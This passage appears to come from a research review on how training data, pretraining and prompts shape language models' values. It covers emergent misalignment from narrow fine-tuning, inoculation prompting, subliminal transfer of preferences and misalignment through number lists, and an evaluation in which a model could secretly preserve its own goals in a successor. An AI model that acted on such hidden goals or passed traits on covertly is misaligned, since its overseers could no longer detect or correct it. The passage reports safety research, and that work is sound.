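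Training examples unrelated to code can also cause misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects made it more misaligned than training it on insecure code did, and that subtly wrong advice was slightly worse than obviously wrong advice. Even harmless examples can have this effect. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues produced some misalignment by training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, but found no such effect with popular tastes.

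A common explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, and later training selects one as the assistant. Insecure code fits a malicious character better than a helpful one. Costa and Vicente cite two findings in support. Researchers found an internal feature that responds to quotations from morally dubious characters, and could raise or lower misalignment by strengthening or weakening it. Other work suggests that models can learn to be broadly misaligned more easily than to misbehave on only one task. This resembles image classifiers' tendency to learn easy features, except that here the easy solution depends on what the model learned in pretraining.

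### Which models generalize this way

Emergent misalignment is less regular than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned versions of 12 open-weight models, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on secure and on insecure code, using two random seeds. Each version completed 240 neutrally worded sentences three times, and another AI model scored the completions from 0 to 10. The researchers counted emergent misalignment only when the version trained on insecure code scored significantly worse than the one trained on secure code. Two models met this test with both seeds: the insecure-code versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 3.1 and 4.4 points worse, and those of Qwen3-235B scored 1.0 and 1.2 points worse. Three models met the test with one seed, and seven met it with neither.

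Larger models tended to be more susceptible ($r = 0.67$). Size is part of a network's architecture, but models of different sizes often also differ in developer and training history, so this correlation doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. The base version of DeepSeek-V3.1 has the same architecture as the assistant version but lacks the assistant training. Its scores fell by only 1.3 and 2.3 points, and only the second drop was significant. Since the architecture and fine-tuning examples were the same, earlier training seems to have affected the result, although two seeds are too few to be sure.

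A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each piece of text, and earlier work had found that such models lost less of their safety training during fine-tuning. The two consistently affected models both have this design, so Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that size matters more than design. However, every downloadable model above 200 billion parameters in their sample is a mixture of experts, so the sample can't show how an ordinary transformer of that size would respond.

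The choice of fine-tuning examples can matter more than any of these factors. Schreiber and Goldstein cite another group's finding that Qwen3-32B showed no emergent misalignment after fine-tuning on insecure code but gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time after medical fine-tuning. This may partly explain why *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes emergent misalignment as robust across model families and sizes, since much of the later work uses bad advice instead of code.

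Misalignment is also hard to measure. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* notes that the same answers can get substantially different scores when the judge or the cut-off changes. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, but that most of the apparent effect came from a difference in the length of the training answers. When the researchers evened out the lengths, the quick cure disappeared.

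There is also more direct evidence that the starting model matters. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' internal responses to the test questions before any narrow fine-tuning. These responses helped predict how aligned the models' answers to particular questions would be after the fine-tuning.

The length of training also affects how a model generalizes. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during fine-tuning and found that misalignment usually appeared after the model had mostly learned to write insecure code. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired 93% of the skill by step 8 of 40, before its alignment dropped. In five of the seven runs with emergent misalignment, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the skill. The transformers that learned to form questions also changed how they generalized long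 after they had mastered the training task, though researchers had hoped for that change.

### An instruction added to the training examples

If a model becomes misaligned because of what its training examples imply, changing the implication should change what it learns. Tan and colleagues tested this with inoculation prompting. They added an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to those examples, trained the model as usual, and then tested it without the instruction.

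Their simplest experiment resembles those that train image classifiers on ambiguous data. They trained GPT-4.1 three times on the same answers to mathematics problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without any instruction, the model learned both habits and applied them to unrelated questions. When "You always speak in Spanish" preceded every training example, the model later answered in English, often in capitals. When the instruction was about capital letters instead, it answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

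The method also worked on emergent misalignment. Training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced misaligned answers in models trained on insecure code, examples of cheating at tasks, or unpopular tastes. The models still learned to write insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein report that the rate of misaligned answers in GPT-4.1-mini fell from roughly 20% to 3%, and Tan and colleagues also found a reduction in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

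The meaning of the instruction matters. Tan and colleagues wrote a placebo that closely resembled one of their effective instructions but described ordinary coding instead of subtle errors, and the placebo gave no protection. They suggest that an accurate instruction makes the examples less surprising, so the model is under less pressure to change its behaviour in general. On this account, the educational requests in the original study worked the same way.

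In another experiment, they first taught a small Qwen model to write in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". Instructions that relied on these associations worked as inoculation only after the model had learned the associations. The architecture and the inoculated examples were the same before and after this training, so the difference came from the starting weights.

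A second paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), predicts that an instruction protects better the more strongly it produces the unwanted behaviour before training. Suppose the examples show a behaviour 90% of the time. If the instruction already makes the model behave that way 80% of the time, training has to add only 10 points, so little change can carry over to other situations. If the instruction has no effect, training has to add nearly all 90. This limits the method in practice, because models trained to be safe often refuse to misbehave when asked. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that several such instructions failed to produce either bad advice or broader misalignment in models that hadn't yet been fine-tuned.

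Inoculation doesn't remove the unwanted behaviour completely. Tan and colleagues still got misaligned answers from inoculated models with some instructions. One was "You write insecure code", which they hadn't used in training and which doesn't ask for harmful opinions. They couldn't fully explain this result.

### Pretraining on stories about AI

Pretraining data can also influence how an assistant behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch with the same architecture, changing only the text about AI. The first model learned from ordinary web text, and the second from the same text with most documents about AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that described AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

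The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it situations with two possible actions. In one situation, the model had to design its own successor and could either follow its developers' goals or secretly preserve its own. The researchers wrote synthetic documents about the situations in one group of questions, which was based on articles and similar sources, but not about those in a second group, which was based on textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

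| Text about AI in pretraining | Questions covered by the synthetic documents | Questions not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about good behaviour had a large effect, even on questions they did not cover. The evidence that stories about bad AI make a model worse is weaker. Choosing randomly between the two actions would give a score of 50%, so the models that scored 45% and 51% may have had little preference. Adding stories about bad AI also made no difference to the second group of questions. However, removing text about AI lowered both scores, which suggests that ordinary web text about AI has some harmful influence.

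All four models then received the same further training as assistants. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about good behaviour chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained on text about bad behaviour now also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

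Developers may not need to repeat all of pretraining. When the researchers added documents about good behaviour only in a final stage with 1% as much text, the finished assistant chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the documents were present throughout. The models trained on good behaviour scored 2 to 4 points lower on average across seven tests of general ability.

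This well-controlled experiment shows that pretraining data can change a model's apparent values. But the researchers trained each version only once because of the cost, and a choice between two written actions is a simple test. The test measures how the model predicts an AI assistant would behave, which could differ from what the model does over a long task. The documents also didn't protect the models against emergent misalignment from later fine-tuning, so a good average score didn't mean that a model's values would withstand every kind of new data.

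### Preferences hidden in numbers

A model can learn a behaviour from examples that a person would see as unrelated to it, which Cloud and colleagues call subliminal learning. They told GPT-4.1 nano, the "teacher", that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only answers made up of numbers and punctuation, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model, the "student", on 10,000 of them. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% afterwards. Numbers from a model that hadn't been told it loved owls had no such effect.

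Misalignment can spread in the same way. Cloud and colleagues used a GPT-4.1 model that had been trained on insecure code to generate lists of numbers. They removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained a student model on the rest. The student gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students whose teachers had been trained on secure or educational code.

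The effect depended on which model learned from the numbers. Numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano changed another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but did not reliably change Qwen2.5, and numbers generated by Qwen2.5 did not reliably change GPT-4.1 nano. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could influence each other, probably because they started from the same weights.

A short derivation shows why shared weights help. Let teacher and student start with the same weights, and let $\Delta$ be the small change that gives the teacher its preference. For any input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ shows how the output responds to small changes in the weights. If the student learns by reducing its squared error against the teacher's output, its first step is proportional to $J^\top J\Delta$. This step points at least partly in the teacher's direction, since

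$$\Delta^\top (J^\top J\Delta) = \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0 .$$

Copying the teacher on any input, whether a list of numbers or something else, moves the student towards the teacher's preference unless $J\Delta$ is exactly zero. If the student starts from different weights, the difference between the two outputs is no longer $J\Delta$, and this movement is no longer guaranteed. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version. Their proof covers only one small training step, so it explains why the effect can occur but not how large it will be after full training.

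Other researchers have found that the effect is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to prefer wolves. The model named the wolf in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same opening instruction as training, but in only 12.9% with no instruction, compared with 8.9% before training. The effect was strongest at intermediate sizes of the LoRA correction and vanished when they trained all the weights.

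### Why this is evidence about weights

In subliminal learning, the same data affect one kind of model and not another, and either architecture or weights could explain the difference. Models that share a base model share both, while GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5 differ in both, so a failure of transfer between them could come from either. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to keep the architecture the same and change the weights.

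Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using versions of Pythia, a small transformer, with different random starting weights or with the pretraining text in a different order. They also paired Pythia with OLMo, a transformer of a different design. The table shows how many students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did, and how much those students' preference typically rose.

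| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different text order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same text order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and text order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Two Pythia models with the same architecture but different weights passed on very little to each other, about as little as Pythia and OLMo did. This is good evidence that most of the difference comes from the weights. The comparison with OLMo is rough because OLMo was also less affected by its own numbers, with a median rise of 9.6 points.

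These results also contradict the earlier claim that subliminal learning requires a shared base model. Some transfer occurred in every pairing, and Tang and colleagues found it in Pythia even when they trained all the weights, contrary to what Nief and colleagues found in larger models. Others have seen weak transfer between model families. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model with a preference for cats wrote a million number lists. After training on the lists, a Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers. A Llama student did so in a few percent, although it had never named the cat before training.

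Transfer between different models is easier when the student receives more than text. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues trained students to match the probability the teacher gave to every possible next word. Students whose weights differed from the teacher's acquired the preference about as well as those with the same weights. Part of the reason is that the teacher's probabilities for animal names revealed its preference directly. In a version that used only the teacher's most likely words, transfer dropped sharply when the researchers left out those names.

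Cloud and colleagues also tested this with small classifiers of handwritten digits. They gave a teacher meaningless extra outputs and trained a student to copy only those outputs on random images. The student learned to recognise digits if it started from the teacher's weights or if the researchers had first matched its behaviour to the teacher's, while differences in architecture mattered far less.

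Inherited weights depend partly on data, because they result from earlier training as well as random initialization. A developer who fine-tunes an existing model inherits the effects of data that someone else chose, and may not know what that data was.

### No comparison across designs

Almost every language model in this research is a transformer. The main alternatives include state-space models such as Mamba, which process text in order and store information from it in an internal state, instead of comparing every word with every other as transformers do. If architecture strongly influenced values, a comparison between these designs would probably show it.

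Researchers have compared architectures for purposes other than studying values. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained transformers and Mamba2 on the same sequences with the same settings and tested them on artificial tasks. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) compared how five models represent concepts internally. For each concept, it checked whether the most similar other concept was the same in two models. On one set of concepts, the match rate at the final layer was 39% for pairs of transformers and 23% for pairs that included Mamba. The gap almost disappeared three quarters of the way through the networks. Mamba and transformers can therefore have partly similar representations, but similar representations don't guarantee similar values.

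No published study appears to have trained a transformer and a different kind of language model on the same text and compared how they generalize values. Without one, nobody can tell whether emergent misalignment depends on self-attention, or whether a state-space model would respond to inoculation or to stories about well-behaved AI as a transformer does. The success of data interventions doesn't show that architecture is unimportant, because the experiments kept it nearly constant. A useful study would pretrain both designs on the same documents, give them the same assistant training, and fine-tune each on secure, insecure and educational code with several seeds.

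### Changing the wording of a request

A developer can also influence a model's preferences without training it. Gavrikov and colleagues moved a vision language model's shape bias between 49% and 72% by rewording the question. They had another language model propose questions, gave it the resulting shape bias and accuracy, and had it propose more. Simply asking for the shape or the texture also shifted the bias, though more easily towards texture. A neutral question often gave nearly the same result as asking for the shape, which suggests that the models were already using shape where they could.

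The choice between the two cues seems to happen mostly in the language model. In the models that Gavrikov and colleagues examined, the image encoder passed on both cues, but the language model usually gave nearly all its confidence to one answer. A larger language model was no easier to steer. Prompt wording had less effect on the preference between coarse and fine detail, which moved by only about 6 points in each of the two models they tested.

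Wording also affects what a model infers from new examples. In *The In-Context Inductive Biases of Vision-Language Models Differ Across Modalities*, Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) gave older models (Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini) the kind of puzzle that psychologists use with children. A green cube was a "dax" and a yellow sphere a "fep", and the model had to name a yellow cube. Either name was reasonable, because the cube matched the dax in shape and the fep in colour. Overall, the models relied on shape somewhat more than on colour.

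The models' preference for shape depended on how the researchers presented the objects. It was usually stronger with photographs than with written descriptions, but in an odd-one-out task Claude relied more on shape when the objects were described in text. Models also relied more on shape when a description mentioned shape before colour than when colour came first. Allen and colleagues suggest that the models may treat the first feature as more important, as people sometimes do in conversation. Because the preference varied while each model's weights stayed the same, a single score for a model's preference can be misleading.

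A prompt can bring back behaviour that training seemed to have removed. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a GPT-4o model first on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. On the eight usual test questions, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. When the researchers added an instruction that resembled the original coding examples, the model again gave a substantial number of misaligned answers to two of the questions.
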